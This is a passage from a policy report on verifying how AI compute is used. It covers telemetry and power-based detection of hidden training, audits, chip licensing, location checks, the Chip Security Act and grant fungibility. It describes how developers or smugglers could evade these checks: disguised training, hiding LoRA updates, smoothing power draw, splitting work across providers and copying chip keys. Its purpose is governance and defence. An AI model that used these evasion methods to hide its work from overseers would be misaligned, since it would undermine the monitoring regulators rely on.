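*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses readings Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once a second. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of chip, covering training, inference and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. Taking these readings doesn't slow the chips down, whereas another 2026 system that used more detailed counters made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long.

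They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. One disguise mixed small amounts of training into a stream of inference, and another made training use little memory. The original classifier missed some disguises completely. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had been trained on and averaged 95.2% accuracy on outside disguises that it had not been trained on. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on new disguises made by attackers who could study the classifier's inner workings.

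The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. If that rate applied to every half-minute sample, an honest customer's chip would set off about 88 false alarms a day, so a provider would have to look for patterns lasting hours. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that nobody tampers with the readings. This is reasonable when a cloud company monitors a customer who cannot alter the host machine, but less reasonable when a government monitors the cloud company, which controls the software that reports the readings.

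An auditor can avoid that problem by bringing the measuring equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of the classifier's training data. Training was recognisable mainly because the chip draws less power while it updates the weights. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but accuracy hardly fell when they kept only one reading in 256, so cheaper equipment might be enough.

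Four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it hadn't seen that disguise before. The fourth involves training only a small set of added weights (LoRA) and hiding the brief updates among ordinary inference. The classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time, rising to at least 98% once Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the dip in power. But they tested only one chip, and a real auditor would need access to the inside of the machines.

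Kimpson and colleagues looked for the once-a-second cycle in the power supply of a whole facility. The cycle drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, so a simple test for a fixed rhythm soon loses it. Their method tracks the drift. In simulated data it caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of honest five-minute windows. The meter needed only two readings a second.

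Of eight ways of disguising training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle hid it well. The strongest form of this disguise hid 73% of five-minute windows, but the detection method still caught 87% of such runs over a day. In a small training test, training with this disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. Longer monitoring would not have caught every run, since 25 of the 200 simulated runs produced too little evidence for the method ever to flag them.

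| | Chip's own readings | Probe on the power cable | Meter for the whole facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
| Data | 1,404 runs on nine models of chip | 1,610 recordings from one chip | Simulation |
| Without disguise | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of runs caught |
| Hardest new disguise | 43% to 87% caught | 48% to 88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 27% of five-minute windows caught, 87% of runs within a day |
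| Main condition | Nobody alters the readings | Access to each machine | Real sites behave like the simulation |

None of the three studies measured a real cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight at a time. They caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips, which is encouraging because leading models need far more than eight. The simulated results are less certain, because Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements but had to build their own model of inference and did not check it against a real site.

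A facility could also hide the rhythm of training with batteries or other storage that smooths its power demand. Operators may install these anyway to avoid disturbing the electricity grid. The auditor could instead measure power between the storage and the chips. Legitimate work can also cause false alarms, since a large batch of inference jobs may run in regular cycles that resemble training.

Even a perfect detector of training would help little with the protein grant, because the grant permits training and the hidden language model would produce much the same rhythm as the protein model. Detectors are more useful when the recipient has declared only inference, but the distinction between training and inference is becoming less reliable. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model learns from the results of many attempts at a task, and making those attempts is inference. *Hardware-Level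 Governance of AI Compute* warns that the boundary may stop being useful for regulation as developers spend more compute on inference and fine-tuning becomes more powerful.

### Re-running part of a declared training run

An auditor can check that a recipient trained the model it described by repeating some of the work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers keep enough information about each training run to prove to inspectors how it produced the model. The record would need to include the code, the data, the settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An auditor could then repeat the training between two neighbouring checkpoints and see whether the result matches the later one.

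If the protein group saved a checkpoint after every 1% of its run, re-running ten of the 100 segments would take up to 50,000 chip-hours. If the group had invented 20 of the segments, ten randomly chosen checks would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Five checks would use half as much compute and have a 68% chance.

The re-run also shows how much compute the work takes. If a 1% segment takes 4,200 chip-hours, the whole run should take about 420,000, leaving 80,000 of the group's 500,000 hours unexplained. Failed experiments are common in research and might account for the gap, but the group should have records of those too. The final reports that computing programmes already ask for would not reveal the gap.

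An auditor who re-runs a training job may not get exactly the same weights, even if the developer was honest. Chips do not always add up long lists of numbers in the same order, so small rounding differences build up. The auditor therefore has to accept a margin of error, and a dishonest developer can try to hide changes within it. The auditor also needs the same kind of chips and software as the developer used.

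Re-running the work exposes nearly everything a developer would want to keep from a competitor. The parties could reduce the risk by re-running it on the developer's own machines under supervision, or in a secure facility that releases only the result. Researchers have also looked for less compute-intensive ways to check which data a model learned from. Heim and colleagues note that one such method, proposed by Choi and colleagues in 2023, still requires the developer to share sensitive data.

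### Finding work that nobody declared

A developer could give the auditor an honest record of one training run and say nothing about another. To detect the undeclared run, Shavit proposed that each chip's firmware, its built-in software, occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. An inspector would later examine a sample of chips and ask the owner to match each snapshot to a declared run. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of undeclared training. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large stock of chips outside the system.

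Inspectors need only a small sample of chips if the secret run is large. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and a secret run used 1,000 of them, inspecting about 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that the run used. If the run used only 100 chips, inspectors would need to check about 3,000. Both figures assume that every chip involved kept a usable snapshot.

The auditor receives either snapshots of a model's weights or short digital fingerprints of them. Fingerprints reveal much less, but the owner would have to disclose more to show which run produced a given fingerprint. The main expense is new firmware that the chip's owner can't disable. Snapshots reveal much more about training than about inference, because answering questions doesn't change a model's weights.

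Another approach would leave little spare capacity for secret work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests requiring proofs that account for more than 95% of a developer's computation. The chips would have to show continually that they were doing agreed calculations or that their memory was full of agreed data. At most 5% of capacity would be free, which for the protein group is 25,000 chip-hours. At 35% utilisation, that is about 3 × 10²² FLOP, below the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. The post describes this as one of its more aggressive measures and offers only a guess at how long developers would take to get round it.

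### Secure hardware that signs a record

Many recent processors, including Nvidia's H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area in which a program can run without the machine's owner reading or changing it. The hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. The auditor receives the attestation and whatever results the customer has agreed to release.

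Some chips can produce a statement identifying a program they ran, which is good evidence that the program ran on that chip. A developer could use it to show that it had run a required safety test and obtained a certain score, without handing over the model. The statement is useful only if somebody has examined the program it identifies. It also depends on the security of the hardware, which researchers have sometimes broken.

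The main drawbacks of these methods are the engineering work they need and possibly slower computing. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated them for auditing AI work in normal commercial use. Another drawback is that the protected area also hides the customer's code and data from the provider, although the provider would still see the chip-hours, power draw and network traffic.

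A signed record of one job doesn't show what the other chips were doing, or what the same chip did the next day. To rule out undeclared work, auditors would need records covering nearly all the time of nearly every chip. Some researchers have designed hardware to prove that no undeclared work took place, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the project behind it as still at an early stage. Similar hardware could also block unlicensed work.

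### Inspecting the site

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, compare serial numbers with sales records, attach meters and look for equipment that doesn't appear in the plans. They can also interview staff, who may know about a secret project that leaves no clear trace in the machines. Shavit considered having chips inspected either on site or at a neutral location.

A visit shows what was in the data centre that day. Sealed meters or snapshots can extend the evidence to the weeks before and after. Without them, an operator given a few days' notice could stop an undeclared job and delete the files before the visit.

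Inspection takes many skilled people. If reading a snapshot took 20 minutes, a sample of 300 chips would take 100 hours, or a little over six working days for two inspectors. Inspectors on site also see the building's layout, security and suppliers, and perhaps the equipment of customers who aren't under investigation.

### Which methods answer which question

| Method | Was the declared work done? | Was anything else done? | Was it for the stated purpose? |
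|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chip-hours | No, though it shows whether there was enough compute | Sets a maximum | No |
| Classifying workloads | Partly, by confirming training or inference | Yes, if the undeclared work is a different kind | No |
| Re-running declared training | Yes, for the parts the auditor repeats | Only by leaving hours unexplained | Partly, because the data show the subject |
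| Matching weight snapshots | Partly | Yes, for training on enough chips | No |
| Signed hardware records | Yes, for the recorded program | Only if the records cover nearly all capacity | Partly, if they cover the data |
| Site inspection | Rarely | Can find hidden chips or equipment | Only if staff or documents reveal it |

Combining these methods works better than using any one alone. For the protein grant, the auditor could take the total hours from the billing records, re-run a small part of the training to estimate how many the declared model needed, and check snapshots if many hours remained unexplained. The group has only 57 chips, so examining all of them would be practical.

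The audit would provide fairly good evidence about the declared work and reasonable evidence about the missing hours. The training data would show that the model concerned proteins linked to heart disease, but not who intended to use it or for what. Confidential records can establish a model's subject, but the auditor needs contracts, emails or evidence of later use to learn its purpose.

### Work spread over several providers

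A provider can add up a customer's use across all its own data centres, but it can't see work the customer has split off to other companies. Egan and Heim's scheme has the same weakness. Heim and colleagues compare this splitting to criminals breaking a large cash deposit into smaller ones to avoid a bank's reporting limit.

Some argue that a high compute limit makes it impractical for developers to avoid the limit by splitting their work among providers. A new generation of leading models has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If the government sets the limit just above what the current generation needs, a developer of the next one would need more than ten providers to stay below the limit at each. Few companies can supply that much compute.

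The argument is much weaker for small grants and low thresholds, where two or three providers may be enough. It also does not cover separate jobs, which a customer can easily spread across providers. To detect these, providers would have to compare records, preferably through a system that reveals a customer's combined total without exposing each provider's customer list. They would also have to classify jobs the same way, or a customer could declare the same work as training to one provider and inference to another.

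### Comparison with nuclear safeguards

Supporters of compute monitoring often compare it, as Shavit does, with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The agency works with measurable amounts. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out a bomb. Inspectors compare a plant's accounts with what they weigh and measure, and they use seals and cameras between visits. Missing material is a serious finding even before inspectors know where it went.

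Inspectors can count chips and notice that some are missing, but computing leaves no lasting physical trace on them. A chip that spent March on a secret training run looks the same in April as one that spent March on weather forecasts. Uranium enrichment, by contrast, leaves tiny particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth long afterwards. Weight snapshots, which are saved copies of a model's weights, are an attempt to create a similar trace on purpose.

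A trained model is also harder to control than plutonium, because anyone who holds its weights can copy them. The nuclear agency can work with a known amount of material that matters for a weapon, but a fixed number of training operations produces a more capable model each year as training methods improve.

Countries that join nuclear safeguards agree by treaty to accept inspectors. Most data centres are not covered by an equivalent treaty, so legal access depends on contracts, national law or conditions on the sale of chips.

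### Confidentiality and conflicts of interest

Measurements that seem harmless can reveal trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of a neural network, and in some cases to reconstruct users' text. An audit probe that takes millions of readings a second could therefore also be used for spying, while a facility meter that takes two readings a second reveals much less. Auditors should take readings as infrequently and as far from the chips as their question allows.

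Customers may worry more about what a government would do with the data. Heim and colleagues mention a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies and citizens to assist the intelligence services, and a 2022 case in which the US government used surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. If foreign customers expect such access, they may move to countries without monitoring. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of sending it everyone's usage data. This would protect most customers, but the government would depend on providers to decide what is suspicious.

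Providers have reasons to be lenient. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips may bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and closing its account sends the business to a competitor. The conflict is greater where the provider owns the AI developer or has invested in it, because the provider would in effect be reporting on itself. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, and Amazon and Microsoft have financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI.

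A provider could also be too strict. Several large cloud companies sell their own AI models, so they could use monitoring to learn about a rival's plans, or use an uncertain classification as an excuse to restrict the rival's service. An outside auditor who checked a sample of decisions, including decisions to take no action, might detect both kinds of abuse.

Heim and colleagues propose spot checks of providers, protection for whistleblowers, extra scrutiny where provider and developer are closely linked, and possibly licences for providers. Equipment owned by the auditor, such as a power meter outside the operator's control, would help because its readings wouldn't depend on the operator's honesty. However, somebody would have to pay for the meter, protect it from tampering and investigate its false alarms. Governments reluctant to hire enough inspectors might be tempted to leave those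 jobs to the provider as well.

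## Licences and location checks built into chips

Meters and audits can show what a recipient did with a chip, but they can't stop the chip from working. Engineers have proposed chips that enforce some conditions themselves, by running only with a current licence, and chips that help prove where they are. These ideas matter most for exported chips, which the seller no longer controls.

### How an offline licence works

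O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss chips that operate only while they hold a valid licence. The chip checks the licence itself, so it doesn't need a connection to whoever issued it. This is why the method has the name "offline licensing". A typical design would work like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a unique identity number in the chip, along with the public key of the licensor, the body that grants permission. A public key lets the chip check a digital signature but not create one.
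2. The licensor writes a short file that names the chip and gives it an allowance, such as a number of operations. It signs the file with a private key that it keeps secret.
3. The owner loads the file, over a network or from a memory stick.
4. The chip checks the signature, its own identity number and the licence's serial number, which must be higher than the last one. The serial number prevents the owner from using an old licence twice.
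5. A meter inside the chip subtracts work from the allowance as the chip runs.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops, or slows to a fraction of its normal speed, until the owner loads a new licence.

The parts that O'Gara and colleagues list for such mechanisms include secure meters, secure memory and counters that only go up.

If the protein group from the earlier example had its own 57 H100s, the grantor could issue a licence for each chip every month. At 35% of peak speed, a chip performs about 9.2 × 10²⁰ operations in a month, so an allowance of 10²¹ would leave a small margin. But if the group improved its software and reached 50% of peak speed, each chip would use up its allowance in 23 days. A licence that counted hours instead of operations would not penalise efficient software.

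A licence can also expire on a date, but the chip then needs a clock that the owner can't set back and that keeps running when the machine is off. A licence for a fixed amount of computation doesn't need a clock, but the owner can make it last longer by leaving the chip idle part of the time.

### Why expiry is more reliable than a stop signal

A grantor could instead switch a chip off by sending a command over the network, but a smuggler could block the command by unplugging the network cable. This would be little inconvenience for a training cluster with its data on site. Cutting off communication doesn't get around an expiring licence, because the chip stops working unless the grantor renews the licence.

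The weakness of this approach is that a chip keeps working until its last licence expires, even in the hands of a forbidden buyer. If 5,000 H100s reached such a buyer with fresh 90-day licences, they could still provide 10.8 million chip-hours. At 35% of peak speed, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With weekly licences, the buyer would get at most 840,000 chip-hours, or about 10²⁴ FLOP.

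Shorter licences make honest owners more dependent on the licensor. If each chip needed a new licence every week, a data centre with 100,000 chips would need 100,000 licences a week. Software could handle that, but if the licensor could not issue licences for a week, the whole site would stop. Slowing chips when their licences expire, instead of stopping them, would limit the damage.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

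An offline licence gives each chip a separate allowance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general device that could apply many rules. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned the work.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, which Petrie and colleagues call the guarantee processor. Data and instructions going to and from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could inspect, encrypt and sign them. Guarantee processors in different machines could exchange signed messages and add up the computation that thousands of chips did on one model. A developer could then prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations without revealing the exact number or the code.

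The owner, a government or a group of governments could control the rules, depending on what the parties agreed. The guarantee processor might also block the chip unless the owner installed new firmware every three months, so the rules would have an expiry date.

A rule could require a licence only for computations above a certain size, which would let a regulator approve individual training runs. If a developer asked to train a model with 10²⁶ operations on 50,000 H100s, for example, the regulator would sign a licence naming the chips, the total number of operations and perhaps a digital fingerprint of the training program. The guarantee processors would keep a joint count and stop the run at the total, after about 66 days at 35% of peak speed. The developer would need a new licence for a second large run. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a large new run could require approval from several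 states.

The same device could also encrypt the finished model's weights so that only chosen devices could decrypt them, and only with certain safeguards in place. A recipient could then hold a copy without being able to run it on other devices, which would solve much of the problem with copied weights.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and support only simpler rules. They also think the devices could govern only the most advanced AI.

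### Locating a chip by signal delay

No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that a chip is nearby. A trusted server at a known place, or "landmark", sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures the round trip. The greatest possible distance is:

distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

For a reply within 10 milliseconds, this gives:

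- at light speed: 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km
- through optical fibre, where light travels about a third slower: 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The fibre figure is more realistic, since most long-distance internet traffic goes through fibre. But an evader could use a radio link, so only the 1,500 km limit is certain. The chip is probably much closer than either figure because cables don't run in straight lines and the chip takes time to sign.

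If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, a 10-millisecond reply rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, because a reply from there would take nearly 17 milliseconds even at light speed. The method is much less useful in Hanoi, which is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would need a reply within about one millisecond to show that a chip there had not crossed the border. Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. According to TechSpot, former engineer Tim Fist expects the method to show which country a chip is in.

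A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't speed it up, so to make a distant chip look close, a smuggler would have to copy its private key to a computer near the landmark. A slow reply is weaker evidence of a chip's location, because a congested network also causes delays. Officials would have to investigate chips that repeatedly answered late or not at all.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite navigation is not a good alternative because its signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake. It also cites IAPS estimates that updating the firmware might cost less than $1 million, and that the world might need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would then cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year in total, less than a tenth of the value of the chips in the Hao Global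 smuggling case.

A location check finds the chip but not the person using it, so it would not detect the remote rentals that the November export rule addresses.

### What each method can enforce

| Condition | Offline licence | Flexible guarantees | Signal-delay check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Yes, with a clock that the owner can't reset | Yes, through expiring licences or firmware | No |
| Quantity | Yes, for each chip | Yes, across many chips | No |
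| Place | No | Yes, by refusing to run far from a landmark | Detects a move but can't stop the chip |
| Scale | Only by limiting how many chips get licences | Yes, by limiting a training run or the size of a cluster | No |
| Purpose | No | No, though it could check which program runs | No |

None of these methods can ensure that a grant is used only for its stated purpose. An offline licence would not stop the protein group from training a language model, and neither would a cap on chip-hours. Under the flexible proposal, the grantor could prevent that by allowing only the declared training program, but neither the chip nor an audit could show what anyone later did with the heart-disease model.

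The signal-delay check is the closest to being put into use. Researchers have demonstrated it on H100s, using servers that Google rents to the public. The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports* reports that Google already uses similar tracking. Nvidia sells software that can report which country a chip is in. A worldwide network of landmarks for enforcing export controls is still at the planning stage.

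Offline licensing is less developed. O'Gara and colleagues describe AI chips that refuse to work without a licence as something manufacturers could design in future, though chips already on sale have the signing and program-protecting hardware a licence would need. The sealed enclosure and guarantee processor also exist only as designs, but they build on the same hardware.

### Tampering and security holes

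Anyone who owns a chip can attack it in private for years. They might open the package to read the secret key, or disturb the power supply so that the chip skips a check. O'Gara and colleagues say that the protections may have to withstand states as well as criminals, and they list this among the unsolved research problems.

Petrie and colleagues propose an enclosure that detects tampering and wipes the keys. It could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. This mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

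The value of an offline licence depends more on whether an attack has to be repeated for each chip than on whether an attack is possible at all. If a skilled technician needed two days to break each chip, unlocking 5,000 chips would take 10,000 working days, or about 40 people for a year. That much work could make a licence useful even without perfect protection. But a software flaw could unlock every chip at once, and a thief who stole the licensor's private key could sign any number of licences.

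Security features can also create weaknesses. A flaw in a licensing system might let an attacker stop a rival's data centre, and a device that can read all data entering and leaving the chip would be an attractive target for spies. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that each side can inspect it. The signal-delay check carries less risk because the chip only has to sign a number. According to Transformer, the check reveals neither the chip's exact location nor its data.

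### Remote shut-off and whoever holds the keys

In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches" or hidden ways in, and that both were bad ideas. Nvidia worries that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips and buy from competitors such as Huawei.

Location checks need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, as their supporters point out. Offline licences are different, because a licensor can shut down a data centre by refusing to renew its licence, though more slowly than with a stop signal. People who want licences in chips should defend that power instead of denying that it exists.

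A government that controls licence renewals could abuse that power by refusing them during a trade dispute or demanding concessions unrelated to AI. A hospital whose chips stopped working would have no quick remedy. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that careless designs could let governments expand surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

Petrie and colleagues propose two protections. Changes to the rules could require the agreement of several states, and some kinds of work could be permitted irrevocably. The first would prevent one government from acting alone, but it might also delay an urgent change. The second would protect the hospital if its work were on the permitted list, but evaders could try to disguise other work as a permitted kind.

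Buyers might also benefit from location checks. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if officials could reliably see where chips ended up, they would have less reason to extend export controls to countries that smugglers route chips through. The November rule requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Thailand and several other countries, so this argument can now be tested in practice.

### Nvidia's position

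The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade association, has been more critical of location checks than Nvidia itself. In March 2026 it called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Industry groups had earlier asked Congress for a full feasibility review before any law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the requirements, calls this a trap, saying the industry wants proof that the technology works worldwide before anyone may deploy it worldwide. It also quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop".

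Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes an interview that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former chip designer, gave to MIT Technology Review in November. Foster said that Nvidia representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, but never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster has an interest in the claim because he sponsors the chip-tracking legislation, but Nvidia's own products make the claim believable.

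Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI would have to use the tool to verify their chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also check customer sites after delivery.

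The announcement shows that Nvidia now accepts location checks for at least some customers. However, smugglers often buy through shell companies that disappear after the sale, and these companies would not install the software. The lack of a signal would show that the chips were missing but would not stop them from working. Nvidia also still plays down the problem. It said in October that the diversion found so far was insignificant beside the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

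### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal on chip location is the Chip Security Act, but press accounts disagree on whether it requires location checks. After the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, Asianet Newsable reported that it mandated location verification. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that it did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off.

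Whether the US *Chip Security Act* would require location checks depends on the version of the bill and on what counts as a location check. The original Senate bill (2025) would have required exporters to fit advanced chips, within 180 days, with mechanisms that "implement location verification". It would also have had the Commerce Department study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, possibly including disabling them.

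The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June 2026 is looser. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips for data centres. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another country that the department names. Any of these would qualify:

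- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- signal-delay checks with a trusted landmark server
- another method that gives the department significant confidence

The June text requires exporters to have a way to check for diversion, which usually means knowing where the chips are, but it does not require a tracker in the chip. ZDNet Korea's account fits the text better. The choice of method matters because an attestation relies on a company's word, and dummy machines can defeat an inventory. The department could require stronger methods in riskier countries, since the text allows it to vary the rules by region and by company.

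The June text also states that the act does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a location-based lock, or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could disable chips without due process. The June wording does not ban such features, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. An outright ban would give more reassurance to foreign customers worried about remote shut-off.

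Two other provisions address the industry's worries about competition. The department would have to report on whether chips with these mechanisms could go to more countries. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, it could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Lawmakers were still circulating revised wording that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put the act in the final defence package with minimal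 changes, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. She described the requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which matches the choice of methods in the June text. Both chambers still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The act would not give officials the power to switch off diverted chips. Foster wanted to go further from the start, and Reuters reported in 2025 that he planned a bill to stop chips from booting without a proper export licence. He now says that next year he will propose licences for operating advanced chips, with each chip checking its own licence before it goes online.

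## What purpose limits cannot reach

Suppose an AI laboratory owns 1,000 chips and plans to use 200 of them for safety research and 800 to build more capable models. A foundation then grants it 200 more chips, for safety research only. An auditor with perfect records confirms that safety researchers used the granted chips for every hour of the year. But the laboratory may have moved its own 200 safety chips to capability work. In that case, it did the same amount of safety research as it would have without the grant.

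Economists call a resource fungible if its owner can swap one unit for another in this way. The laboratory obeys the foundation's terms in every row of this table:

| What the laboratory does | Own chips on safety | Granted chips on safety | Chips on capability work | Extra safety chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives no grant | 200 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Moves all its own safety chips | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 0 |
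| Keeps a fifth of its total on safety | 40 | 200 | 960 | 40 |
| Leaves its own plan alone | 200 | 200 | 800 | 200 |

A grant adds no safety research if the laboratory had already decided how much it wanted to do and the grant is no larger than that amount. A larger grant can require the laboratory to do more. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 chips of its own might receive 300 more for safety research. If it wanted to use a fifth of the total for safety, it would choose 260 chips, but the terms require at least 300. The terms affect this laboratory only when the grant exceeds 250 chips.

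A university group with no chips has no compute of its own to shift to other work when it receives a grant, though it may save money it would have spent on cloud computing. UKRI's criterion about opportunities that would not exist without the machine in effect tests whether a grant would free up resources, but the applicant supplies the answer.

The effect of a safety grant also depends on how the laboratory uses the chips that the grant frees. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. In the model, taking extra safety compute from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers doesn't change when they arrive. The paper doesn't model outside grants, but the same reasoning in reverse suggests that a safety grant could bring new capabilities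 forward if the laboratory moved the freed chips to capability research. Using the chips to serve customers would leave the dates unchanged.

### What happened with earmarked aid

Foreign aid donors have the same problem. When a donor pays for schools, the government can cut its own school budget and spend the savings on something else. *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?*, by Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop, notes that aid for a project that a government would have undertaken anyway pays for other things.

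Two studies of foreign aid by the same economists reached opposite results for different countries. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (Pack and Pack, 1990) found that Indonesia largely spent aid as its donors intended, without reducing its efforts to collect tax or diverting aid to running costs unrelated to development. *Foreign Aid and the Question of Fungibility* (Pack and Pack, 1993) found that the Dominican Republic's government had shifted spending between categories, against the donors' intentions.

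Even the Indonesian result is in dispute. Sugema and Chowdhury (2005), in *Aid and fiscal behaviour in Indonesia*, found that aid for development projects also raised the government's routine spending, which suggests that it freed money for other uses. In sub-Saharan Africa, Devarajan and colleagues found that each dollar of aid raised government spending by 90 cents, so little of it went on tax cuts, but they thought the aid might be partly fungible between types of spending. They also noted that tax relief might be the best use of aid where raising taxes is very costly, so a diverted grant isn't necessarily wasted.

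Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. Donors send some aid through the government's budget and spend some directly, for example on foreign experts. Aid spent directly never enters the budget, so it can look like money the government diverted. Van de Sijpe's *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (not the Indonesian paper of the same title) studies education and health spending and shows that estimates are biased when they don't separate the two kinds of aid.

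An auditor who checks only the logs of a company's own cluster will miss any time the company was granted on a national supercomputer. The auditor needs both sets of records to tell whether the grant replaced computing the company would otherwise have done itself.

The aid studies cannot establish a rate for AI laboratories, but they show that the rate varies between recipients. Compute is probably easier to shift than public money, because a laboratory can reassign most chips by changing a setting in its scheduling software, while a ministry has to get a new budget approved.

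### Matching and maintenance of effort

A grantor can respond by setting conditions on the recipient's own chips. Under a one-for-one matching rule, the laboratory receives 200 chips only if it also uses 200 of its own for safety research, making 400 in total. The rule protects only the matched amount, so a laboratory that had planned to use 300 could cut its own contribution to 200 and still get the full grant. Safety research would then grow by 100 chips. A laboratory that had planned to use only 100 would have to add 100 more, and the total would grow by 300. Matching therefore adds the most safety research when the recipient had planned to do little, but such laboratories may also be the least likely to apply.

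A maintenance-of-effort rule, like those in US federal education grants to states, forbids the recipient to reduce its own spending below an earlier level. For the laboratory, that level would be 200 chips, but it could lower the level by running fewer safety projects in the year before it applied. The rule would also weaken as the laboratory grew. If it expanded to 2,000 chips, it could comply by keeping 200 on safety, although its original share of a fifth would now be 400. Basing the rule on the share would fix this second problem.

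Both rules require the grantor to see how the recipient uses all its compute, far more than the operator of the granted chips can see. They also require an agreed definition of safety research. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating laboratories, regulators are likely to struggle with the definition because most research will probably mix safety with capabilities and the companies know much more about the research than regulators do.

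To address this, the project would require laboratories to publish the code and results from a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25%. A company that used this share for capability research would pay the whole cost while its competitors got the benefit. The project suggests starting at around 5%, which would do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities. But a laboratory would hesitate to use its best unpublished methods in safety experiments, which could make the research less relevant to its real models.

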